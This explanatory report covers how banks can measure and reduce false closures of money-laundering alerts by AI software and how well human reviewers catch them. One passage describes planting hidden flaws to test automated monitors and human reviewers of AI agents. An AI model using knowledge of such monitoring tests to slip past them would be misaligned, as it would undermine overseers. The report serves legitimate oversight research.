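Later events can help a bank find some of its false closures. The police may send a subpoena for a customer's records, or FinCEN may ask banks whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. FFIEC counts law enforcement inquiries among the ways a bank can identify unusual activity. A victim may report a fraud that the bank then confirms, or the bank may file a SAR on a customer whose earlier alert it closed. Every few months, the bank could match these events against its old closures and reopen the alerts that match.

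None of these events proves that the closure was false. A subpoena may concern a witness or a victim, and a later SAR is another judgment by the bank itself, perhaps about new activity.

The absence of later events proves even less. Cooper and colleagues could count a cancer as missed if it appeared within three years of a clear screening, because a growing tumour often brings a patient to a doctor. Successful laundering may never be noticed. Matching old closures to later events therefore gives a minimum number of errors and real examples to learn from.

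When a wrong closure is discovered, the bank should record who reviewed it and how. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records of whether a person reviewed a piece of AI-written work, how much AI helped with the review, and whether defects were found during the review or afterwards. Such records could show a bank whether most of the wrong closures it found late had passed human review.

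### How reviewers' mistakes distort the error rate

In the earlier example, 400 of the 80,000 closures (0.5%) were wrong. Suppose the bank's QA reviewers detect 70% of wrong closures but also fault 1% of sound ones. If they reopened all 80,000, they would detect 280 of the 400 wrong closures and mistakenly fault 796 of the 79,600 sound ones. The observed error rate would be 1,076 in 80,000, or about 1.35%, and only about a quarter of those findings would be real errors.

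The bank would think its software wrongly closed more than two and a half times as many alerts as it did, and would still have missed 120 wrong closures. If it added the 1,076 findings to the 1,600 suspicious alerts it escalated, it would report a false closure rate of 40% instead of 20%.

A standard correction exists for this, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of wrong closures they detect, here 70%) and their specificity (the share of sound closures they pass, here 99%). The observed rate is a mixture of real and mistaken findings:

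observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01345 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00345 ÷ 0.69 = 0.5%, which is correct.

It works so neatly because the example supplies the exact sensitivity and specificity, which a real bank would have to estimate. This table shows what happens if the observed rate stays at 1.345% and the bank's figure for wrongly faulted closures is slightly off:

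| Share of sound closures that the bank thinks its reviewers fault | Corrected error rate | Estimated wrong closures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.07% | 859 |
| 0.8% | 0.79% | 630 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.50% | 400 |
| 1.2% | 0.21% | 169 |
| 1.4% | Below zero | Impossible |

To measure that share, the bank might give reviewers 500 closures it is confident were sound. If they faulted five, the estimate would be 1%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, a wider range than the table covers. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less, since the corrected rate would still be between 0.4% and 0.6% if the bank assumed 60% or 80% instead of 70%.

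Sampling error makes the estimate even less reliable. With a random sample of 600 closures, the standard error on the estimated total was 230 with perfect reviewers, but it rises to about 545 with these reviewers and the correction. That is larger than the true total of 400 that the bank wants to estimate. The corrected rate would be negative in about 18% of samples.

Researchers in other fields have the same trouble with rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules and a checker wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, about half of what it flags is harmless. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, concludes that the corrected count is meaningless at such low rates unless specificity is nearly perfect. It applies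 the correction only within a preselected group of reports, about 78% of which are genuine. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction formula becomes unstable when reviewers do little better than guess, because its denominator is then small.

The formula can't correct a result of zero either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines automated checks on agents that handle transactions, and argues that a near-zero error rate from a checker with low sensitivity gives no information about the true rate. A QA team that only reads files could report no errors for years even if false closures were occurring.

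Rechecking the findings works better than correcting them with a formula. In a sample of 600, the reviewers would fault about eight closures, of which two would be real errors. Having a second, independent investigator recheck those eight would take little work. If that person confirmed 95% of the real errors and only 10% of the mistaken findings, about 77% of the confirmed findings would be real. The recheck would not catch wrong closures that the first reviewers passed, so the bank would still need to reinvestigate some of the closures they passed.

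### What agreement between reviewers is worth

Banks often check their QA by giving the same alerts to two reviewers and measuring how often they agree. Suppose two reviewers with the error rates above independently examine all 80,000 closures. They would agree on 97.8% of them, but of the 1,948 closures that at least one of them would fault, both would fault only 204.

The agreement is high because nearly every closure is sound and both reviewers pass it. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

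kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each faulted 1.345% of closures at random would agree 97.3% of the time, so kappa for the two reviewers is only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The bank should report how often the second reviewer also faults the closures that the first one faulted, since those are the cases where they are most likely to disagree.

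When both reviewers fault a closure, it is very likely to be wrong. In the example, both faulted 204 closures, and 196 of those were wrong. But this depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same incomplete file.

Agreement can also rise just because reviewers see each other's answers. In Cooper and colleagues' data, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of recalls when they couldn't see the first reader's decision and 33.0% when they could. The English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a second reader who goes along with the first can prevent that further review. A bank that let its reviewers see each other's answers would get a higher agreement rate and have fewer disputes to learn from.

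Disagreement is normal even among specialists. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second firearms examiner sometimes repeats an examination without seeing the first examiner's notes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 such cases and settled all eight by discussion. A bank's reviewers can also settle disagreements by discussion, but the bank should keep their original answers, because the reviewer who gives way may have been right. If reviewers still disagree about some closures, the bank can calculate its error rate twice, once counting those closures as wrong and once counting them as correct.

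### Putting known wrong closures in the queue

To test the analysts who confirm closures, rather than the people who reopen alerts afterwards, a bank can use seeded cases, which have a known right answer. It takes a suspicious alert that the software wrongly recommended closing, perhaps in a red-team test, and places it in an analyst's queue with the software's summary attached. The catch rate is the share of these wrong recommendations that analysts reject.

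A seeded case should look like any other until the analyst has decided it. The bank then intercepts it so that nobody files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on an invented customer. Someone outside the review team needs to keep a list of the seeded cases so that the bank can exclude them from its statistics.

If analysts reverse 30 of 50 seeded closures, the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. If they reverse 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. These ranges describe the team. A bank should be careful about judging individuals, because an analyst whose true catch rate is 60% will catch four or fewer of ten seeded closures about one time in six.

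Almost nobody seems to publish such figures for people overseeing AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, outside testers have planted flaws to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

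*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists a similar option called "mystery shopping", in which a firm supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the human reviewer disagrees.

A bank learns more from seeded cases if it measures reviewers' catch rate both in their normal work and without the machine's help, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends. If analysts catch 80% of wrong closures unaided but 30% when they see the agent's summary, they have the skill, and the summary is causing them to miss cases. If they catch 30% both times, hiding the summary won't help.

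### What airports and a crime laboratory learned

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The screener then gets feedback. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

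Some of the images look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of the images. Of these, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

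Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. Some of those detections may reflect skill at spotting fake images, which would not help with a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. In a bank's test, a seeded customer whose file mentions a shell company in the first line would be an obvious fake, like the gun on the purse.

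To avoid this, the Houston laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 invented cases between 2015 and 2018 under the names of real police officers, who had agreed to it. Analysts had completed 901 by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. In some, the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Analysts recognised others by their consecutive case numbers or by a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

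The laboratory gives a coffee shop gift card to analysts who spot a test and explain how they recognised it, and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. A bank could copy this to learn which seeded cases its analysts recognised. Suppose analysts caught 30 of 50 seeded cases, or 60%, but recognised ten of those 30 as tests. Without those ten, they caught 20 of 40, or 50%. The bank should report both figures, because the analysts who recognise tests may be the ones who look most carefully.

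Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. A test that nobody fails can't distinguish good analysts from very good ones, though the laboratory may be excellent. Some cases were also graded leniently. If no fingerprints appeared on an object, for example, the analyst passed by using the right technique. The programme still exposed two procedural weaknesses, including a tick box that both a supervisor and an analyst had overlooked.

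Warning people about a test makes the results look better. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, in both directions, on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. An annual exam for a bank's analysts would probably overstate their catch rate for the same reason.

Seeding too many cases could also make the catch rate misleading. Houston aims to seed 5% of its monthly casework. For a bank with 80,000 closures, that would be 4,000 seeded cases alongside 400 real errors, and analysts might become more alert because wrong closures had become common. Their catch rate could then fall if the bank stopped seeding. A few hundred seeded cases a year would disturb the queue less and still give a usable estimate of the whole team's catch rate.

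### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Most banks already have an override rate, the share of recommended closures that analysts reject, but it doesn't show how many false closures the analysts miss. Suppose two banks each have 80,000 recommended closures, and analysts at both reject 80 of them, or 0.1%. At the first bank, the software wrongly recommended closing 80 alerts, and the analysts caught them all. At the second, it wrongly recommended closing 400, and the analysts caught only 80, so the bank closed 320 suspicious alerts.

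A high rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because analysts who reject many closures may be catching errors or escalating harmless alerts to be safe. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates in general and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

The override rate becomes useful when the bank also knows how often the software is wrong. Each wrong closure that analysts catch is an override, so:

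catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of recommended closures that are wrong

If 0.5% of recommended closures are wrong and reviewers reject 0.1% of all recommended closures, they are catching at most 20% of the errors. The figure may be much lower, because some of the closures they rejected were probably sound. If the software is known to make mistakes and reviewers never override it, they are catching none of them.

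Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the British regulator's view at the time that data protection law might treat reviewers' decisions as fully automated if they routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

A firm cannot tell whether reviewers catch false closures by asking how confident they feel. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a display of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt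 more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, which a bank would miss if it measured only speed and reviewers' confidence.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

Seeded cases measure whether analysts catch errors, but not whether the software's recommendation influenced their decisions. To measure that, the bank can run a trial in which the software assesses every alert but its recommendation is hidden for a random half. The hidden recommendations must include some to escalate as well as some to close. Otherwise, analysts would soon learn that a missing recommendation meant "close".

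*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. Of about 1,900 cases, roughly half were randomly selected to come with a recommendation from a risk assessment tool. Judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and 75.5% when they could, but their error rate did not change. The tool alone made more errors than the judges on two of the three outcomes it predicted, so the extra agreement didn't show that decisions had improved.

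The trial also faced the selective-labels problem, because nobody can observe how someone held on bail would have behaved if released freely. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn which of its closed alerts were suspicious. It can still compare two halves of its alerts if they are split at random, because each half should contain about the same number of suspicious alerts. If investigators confirm more of them in one half, analysts must have closed fewer suspicious alerts in that half.

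Suppose the trial includes 20,000 alerts that the software recommends closing, and analysts see the recommendation for only half of them. Each half contains about 50 alerts that should not be closed. Analysts who see the recommendation escalate ten of these, and those who don't escalate 25. Seeing the recommendation therefore causes about 15 extra false closures, with a wide plausible range of about 3 to 27. The bank learns this without reopening any closed alerts. It also has to count how many harmless alerts the unaided analysts escalate, and the investigators must not know which half an alert came from.

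A trial can also mislead if analysts change as they get used to the software. An analyst who sees the recommendation on half of all alerts regularly practises working without it. Once the bank shows it on every alert, that analyst may rely on it more, in which case the trial will have understated the harm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

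One proposed design randomises analysts instead of cases. Some analysts always see the automated recommendation and some never do. Others start seeing it at different times, and a fourth group stops seeing it at different times. The firm can then compare long-term users with first-time users to see whether people grow more dependent on the recommendation, and compare analysts who have just lost it with those who never had it to see whether the former users' skills have declined.

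In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, their design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases alone, and more than 3,600 if past exposure had little influence. The design also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout, which may not be true of an agent whose supplier updates its model. A bank with 30 analysts would do better to randomise alerts and treat the result as a likely underestimate of how much its analysts depend on the tool.

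### From the catch rate to missed cases

The catch rate matters because of what it does to the false closure rate of the whole process:

share of suspicious alerts missed = share the software wrongly closes × (1 − catch rate)

The software in the example wrongly closes 20% of suspicious alerts, or 400 out of 2,000. If analysts catch half of these, the bank misses 10% of suspicious alerts. If they catch a tenth, it misses 18%, only slightly better than the 20% it would miss with no review.

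| Catch rate | Wrong closures reversed | Wrong closures that stand | Share of suspicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 20% |
| 10% | 40 | 360 | 18% |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 10% |
| 80% | 320 | 80 | 4% |

Uncertainty about the analysts' catch rate also makes the bank's estimate of missed alerts uncertain. If analysts caught 30 of 50 seeded cases, the bank would estimate that it misses 8% of suspicious alerts, with a plausible range of about 5% to 11%.

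The calculation can badly underestimate what the bank misses if the seeded cases are easier to catch than the software's real mistakes. Suppose the bank seeds ordinary suspicious alerts, and analysts catch 80% of them. The bank would conclude that it misses 4%. But the software probably escalates most ordinary suspicious alerts already. The ones it wrongly closes may be those with a missing document or a failed search, and analysts who see the same incomplete file might catch only 10%. The bank would then be missing 18%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), from a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, also notes that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable as well as on the overseer's ability.

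Pistillo and colleagues' version of the test avoids the multiplication. The bank would insert suspicious activity at the start of the process and count how much gets past both the software and the analysts. If it inserts 200 suspicious alerts and 36 end up closed, it misses 18% of cases like these. The bank would still need the separate catch rate to know whether to fix the software or the review.

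## Which changes reduce false closures, and what do they cost?

The most direct way to reduce false closures is to raise the standard for closing an alert. Software should close one only if it has positive evidence of an innocent explanation, or if its search was complete enough that it would probably have found signs of a guilty one. For the garden centre, last April's statements would be positive evidence if they showed the same spring rise. A search for earlier alerts might be complete enough if it covered the owner's name, address and both customer numbers, but finding nothing under one number would not be enough.

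Some alerts will meet neither standard and still give no clear reason for suspicion, so the software also needs a "not enough evidence" option. Torres and colleagues built part of this into their AML system. It must list missing and contradicting evidence separately from the evidence for its recommendation, and propose next steps such as requesting information or checking related accounts. It can also return "monitor", but the researchers meant that for borderline alerts. An alert with gaps in its file may not be scored as borderline, because a blank file can easily produce a low risk score.

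The extra answer helps only if someone then gets the evidence. If a bank puts these alerts on a watch list with no owner or deadline, it has effectively closed them.

### How sure should a bank be before closing?

Suppose that a full review of an alert costs $40 and a missed suspicious case costs $20,000. (Both figures are invented.) Closing the alert saves $40 but risks $20,000, so it is the cheaper choice on average only if:

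chance that the alert is suspicious × $20,000 < $40

The closing threshold is therefore $40 ÷ $20,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500. In the earlier example of empty searches, an alert still had a 1.4% chance of being suspicious after a weak search found nothing. Closing it would cost about $285 on average, so the bank should review it. After a good search found nothing, the chance was 0.1% and closing the alert would cost about $21 on average, so the bank should close it.

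This assumes reviewers always recognise a suspicious case. If they do so only 70% of the time, the threshold rises to $40 ÷ ($20,000 × 0.7), or about 0.29%. So a bank with careless reviewers could justify closing more alerts without review, although it would do better to improve its reviews.

The threshold should apply to groups of similar alerts, not to the average of all closures. In the sampling example, 0.5% of the bank's 80,000 closures were wrong, which is above the threshold. But the 72,000 closures with low risk scores had an error rate of 0.14%, so the bank can keep closing those. The other 8,000 had an error rate of 3.75%, and reviewing them all would cost $320,000. If the reviewers caught all 300 errors in that group, the bank's false closure rate would fall from 20% to 5%.

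The bank can't estimate these probabilities from the software's stated confidence unless it has checked that confidence against actual outcomes. It needs large random samples to test for an error rate as low as 0.2%. By the rule of three, the bank would have to reinvestigate about 1,500 closures of one kind and find no errors before it could be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 0.2%.

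### Why the cost of a miss is hard to price

The two largest penalties described earlier give very different prices. UBS paid $125 million over about 61,500 poorly monitored wires, or roughly $2,000 a wire. FinCEN's penalty against U.S. Bank was $185 million, or about $87,000 for each of its 2,121 late SARs. If a review costs $40, the threshold is 2% at the UBS price and 0.05% at the U.S. Bank price. The bank could close alerts after the weak search at the lower price, but couldn't close them even after the good search at the higher one.

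Neither figure measures the cost of a missed case, because most of UBS's wires were probably legitimate and both penalties punished years of bad management as well as missing reports.

Rules that American agencies proposed in 2026 would focus supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports. But data problems that materially impair a firm's compliance programme would count as a material failure, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). A bank might therefore pay no penalty for a single miss but could pay a large one for 400 misses caused by one broken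 search. Software tends to produce systemic failures because it repeats the same mistake on every similar alert.

Much of the harm from money laundering falls on people outside the bank, such as fraud victims, so a bank that counts only its own expected losses will close too many alerts. The threshold can help a bank decide how far to investigate, but once the bank has reason to suspect a reportable transaction, the law requires a report regardless of the expected losses.

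A bank that can't agree on what a missed case costs can estimate the figure it already uses implicitly from the alerts it closes. If it closes alerts that have a 1% chance of being suspicious to save $40 each, it is treating a missed case as costing no more than $4,000. Its board may find that dollar figure easier to judge than a threshold.

### How AIDA decides

Tsegai and colleagues built a stricter standard for closing into AIDA, the system that missed far fewer attacks than the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH. The name stands for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis. Three agents handle each alert in turn:

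1. The Strategist chooses what to search for. An ordinary program, not a language model, runs each search and logs whether it found records, found nothing or failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a decision and cite the log entries that support it.
2. The Adversary sees the alert, the decision and the log, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the decision, or for a specific gap that could change it. It can't run searches itself.
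3. The Judge weighs the decision and the challenge against the evidence. It then gives a verdict or sends the case back with a request for particular evidence.

AIDA's Judge can escalate a case only with concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss a case, it needs an innocent explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation. Under its instructions, finding no other suspicious events is not enough by itself. If there isn't enough evidence for either decision, the investigation continues for up to three rounds in total, and the Judge must choose in the last one.

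In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack. The Adversary pointed out that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best of the five approaches it was compared with dismissed 40.4%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and the others sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. Of the 230 alerts it escalated, 218 were attacks, so little of the extra work was wasted. A bank should not expect the same 18.4%, because 18.0% of the benchmark's alerts were attacks, and any system that caught nearly all of them would have to escalate about that many.

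The software cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 to $0.107 for the other approaches. At 100,000 alerts a year, that would be about $11,000, the price of 275 human reviews at $40 each. The software took 12.7 seconds per alert.

### Which part of AIDA did the work?

The researchers removed parts of AIDA and reran it on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks. The counts of attacks and false alarms below are calculated from the rates they published.

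| Version | Attacks caught (of 54) | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and they largely determine its cost.)

When the Adversary made the final decision instead of a separate Judge, false alarms rose from one to nine and the F1 score fell from 0.952 to 0.895, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. Removing only the Adversary barely changed F1, so the experiment doesn't establish that the challenge helps. Including the Adversary more than doubled token use.

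The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system. In the main test with GPT-4.1, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly removing a false alarm, and never reversed the Strategist when it had dismissed a real attack. The debate between agents therefore saved analysts' time, but the fall in missed attacks must have come mostly from how the Strategist investigated.

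The Strategist's instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try different searches when the first ones find little. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the five earlier approaches made about as many before dismissing as before escalating. For every attack alert that reached a final decision, at least one search had returned records. This is encouraging because better instructions and a log that separates empty searches from failed ones would cost a bank much less than three agents. But the researchers didn't test the instructions and the log separately, so nobody knows which mattered more.

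The instructions may also have suited this benchmark unusually well. They include a reminder that the alert itself is often the only sign of a scanning attack, and 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning, 220 of them from scans of web servers. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. AIDA missed only three of the 220 web-server alerts, but it missed all three alerts about scans for network services and one of the two about an attempt to gain administrator rights. Those five alerts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the four misses are a reason to be careful about applying the 3.1% to other kinds of alert.

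A second scenario, with the same instructions, included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, though with so few alerts the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a much larger scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed based on that incomplete evidence. The system could miss the old alerts under the garden centre owner's previous customer number in the same way, because a challenger that can't search has little chance of finding them.

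GPT-4.1 also settled every case in the first round, so the main test could not measure whether asking for more evidence works. In extra rounds, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong decisions and made no new errors, but Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 and changed 33 correct decisions to wrong ones. On the 300 alerts, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of attacks.

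AIDA's log gives an analyst the evidence, the challenge and any unresolved gaps. Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether analysts would use the log to catch mistakes, or how long they would take to read it.

### What other measures would cost

A bank can also change what its analysts must do, or which alerts software may close. This table applies five such measures to the bank with 80,000 closures, of which 400 are wrong, at $40 for each full review:

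| Measure | Extra work in a year | Errors it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Required-evidence checklist | A few more minutes per alert for analysts, or a few more searches for software | Anything not on the list |
| No auto-closure of high-scoring alerts | 8,000 reviews ($320,000) | The 100 wrong closures with low scores |
| Reopening when facts change | 1,600 reviews ($64,000) if it affects 2% of closures | Wrong closures where no new fact arrives |
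| Reviewer decides before seeing the recommendation | Up to 80,000 full reviews ($3.2 million) | Evidence missing from the file |
| Second reviewer for every closure | 80,000 reviews ($3.2 million) | Mistakes that both reviewers make |

Checklists have the most direct evidence from working analysts. In *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), three experienced staff at a commercial security centre agreed on a four-stage process for first review. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, how the affected machine has behaved, and whether there is evidence of an actual attack. Ten first-level analysts then classified real alerts and staged attacks, some with the process and some without.

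People who followed the process were 2.5 times as likely to be accurate. This presumably refers to odds, so it could mean a rise from 70% to about 85%. Accuracy counts needless escalations as well as missed attacks, so the figure doesn't measure the reduction in false closures alone. The centre's second-level analyst, who apparently also drafted the process, supplied the right answers, which might favour people who followed it.

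A checklist for alerts about structuring could require analysts to check last year's statements, earlier alerts under every customer number, and accounts held by relatives or at the same address. Software could block closure while any item is missing. Each item should record whether the search worked and what it found, because a ticked box for a failed search would make the closure look better without improving it. Kersten and colleagues warn that written playbooks go out of date, and that reducing analysts to following fixed steps may contribute to burnout.

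### Limiting and reopening closures

Restricting auto-closure to low-risk alerts fits the direction of American regulation, since FinCEN's proposed rule would have banks give more attention to higher-risk customers. No good experiment shows how many false closures this restriction prevents. The saving in the table depends on the risk scores reflecting actual risk. If a blank field lowers the score, the system will still auto-close alerts that people should review.

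If a rare type of alert appears 200 times a year, the bank would need more than seven years to collect the 1,500 closures needed to show that software handles it safely. Having people review all 200 would cost only $8,000 a year.

Some new facts should reopen an alert automatically. In sanctions screening, firms often keep a "false hit list" of customers who resemble a sanctioned person but whom staff have cleared, and the software then suppresses further alerts about them. The US sanctions office, OFAC, advises firms in its 2015 *False Hit Lists Guidance* not to let the list suppress alerts caused by a new or changed sanctions entry, and to review a cleared customer whose ownership, address or business changes.

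Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet On Sanctions Due Diligence* describes an American financial institution that put a sanctioned customer on its false hit list because a general licence allowed the transactions. The customer stayed on the list after the licence expired, and the institution continued to deal with them.

To do the same for money-laundering alerts, a bank has to record which facts each closure relied on. If it closed the garden centre's alert because the business trades in spring, it should reopen the alert when it learns that the business has shut. American banks would do this by choice, since they don't have to document why they didn't file a SAR. FinCEN (2025) doesn't require a separate review of a customer after a bank files one, if the bank's controls are reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity. Reopening also comes late, possibly after the money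 has gone.

### Deciding first, and asking a second person

If analysts have to write down their own decision before they see the software's, they can't simply agree with it. Researchers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function. In one-off decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), but the paper also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing methods failed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made the bias worse.

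People may also resist it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the methods that worked best in earlier research frustrating or cumbersome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, an analyst who writes "busy season" before seeing the software's reasons to doubt that explanation might defend it.

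The main drawback of deciding first is that analysts must also investigate first, which removes most of the time a recommendation saves. Deciding first may also produce more false alarms. In Bono's phishing trial, among harmless emails that the agent had cleared, analysts wrongly flagged 14% when they saw its verdict and 35% when they worked without it. A similar gap on the bank's 79,600 correct closures would mean about 16,700 more needless escalations. A bank could limit both problems by asking analysts to decide first only on high-scoring alerts.

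No published trial seems to have tested a second human reviewer on closed alerts, so the benefit has to be estimated. Suppose the first reviewers catch half of the 400 wrong closures, leaving 200, or about 0.25% of all closures. If second reviewers would catch half of those, each second review would prevent an average loss of $25 (0.25% × 50% × $20,000), which is less than the $40 it costs. Among the high-scoring closures, where about 1.9% would still be wrong, each second review would prevent an average loss of about $190.

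But if most of the remaining errors come from records missing from the file, the second reviewer might catch only 10% of them. A second review would then be worth about $38 even for the high-scoring closures, slightly less than it costs. The bank would do better to spend the money on a new search for those records.
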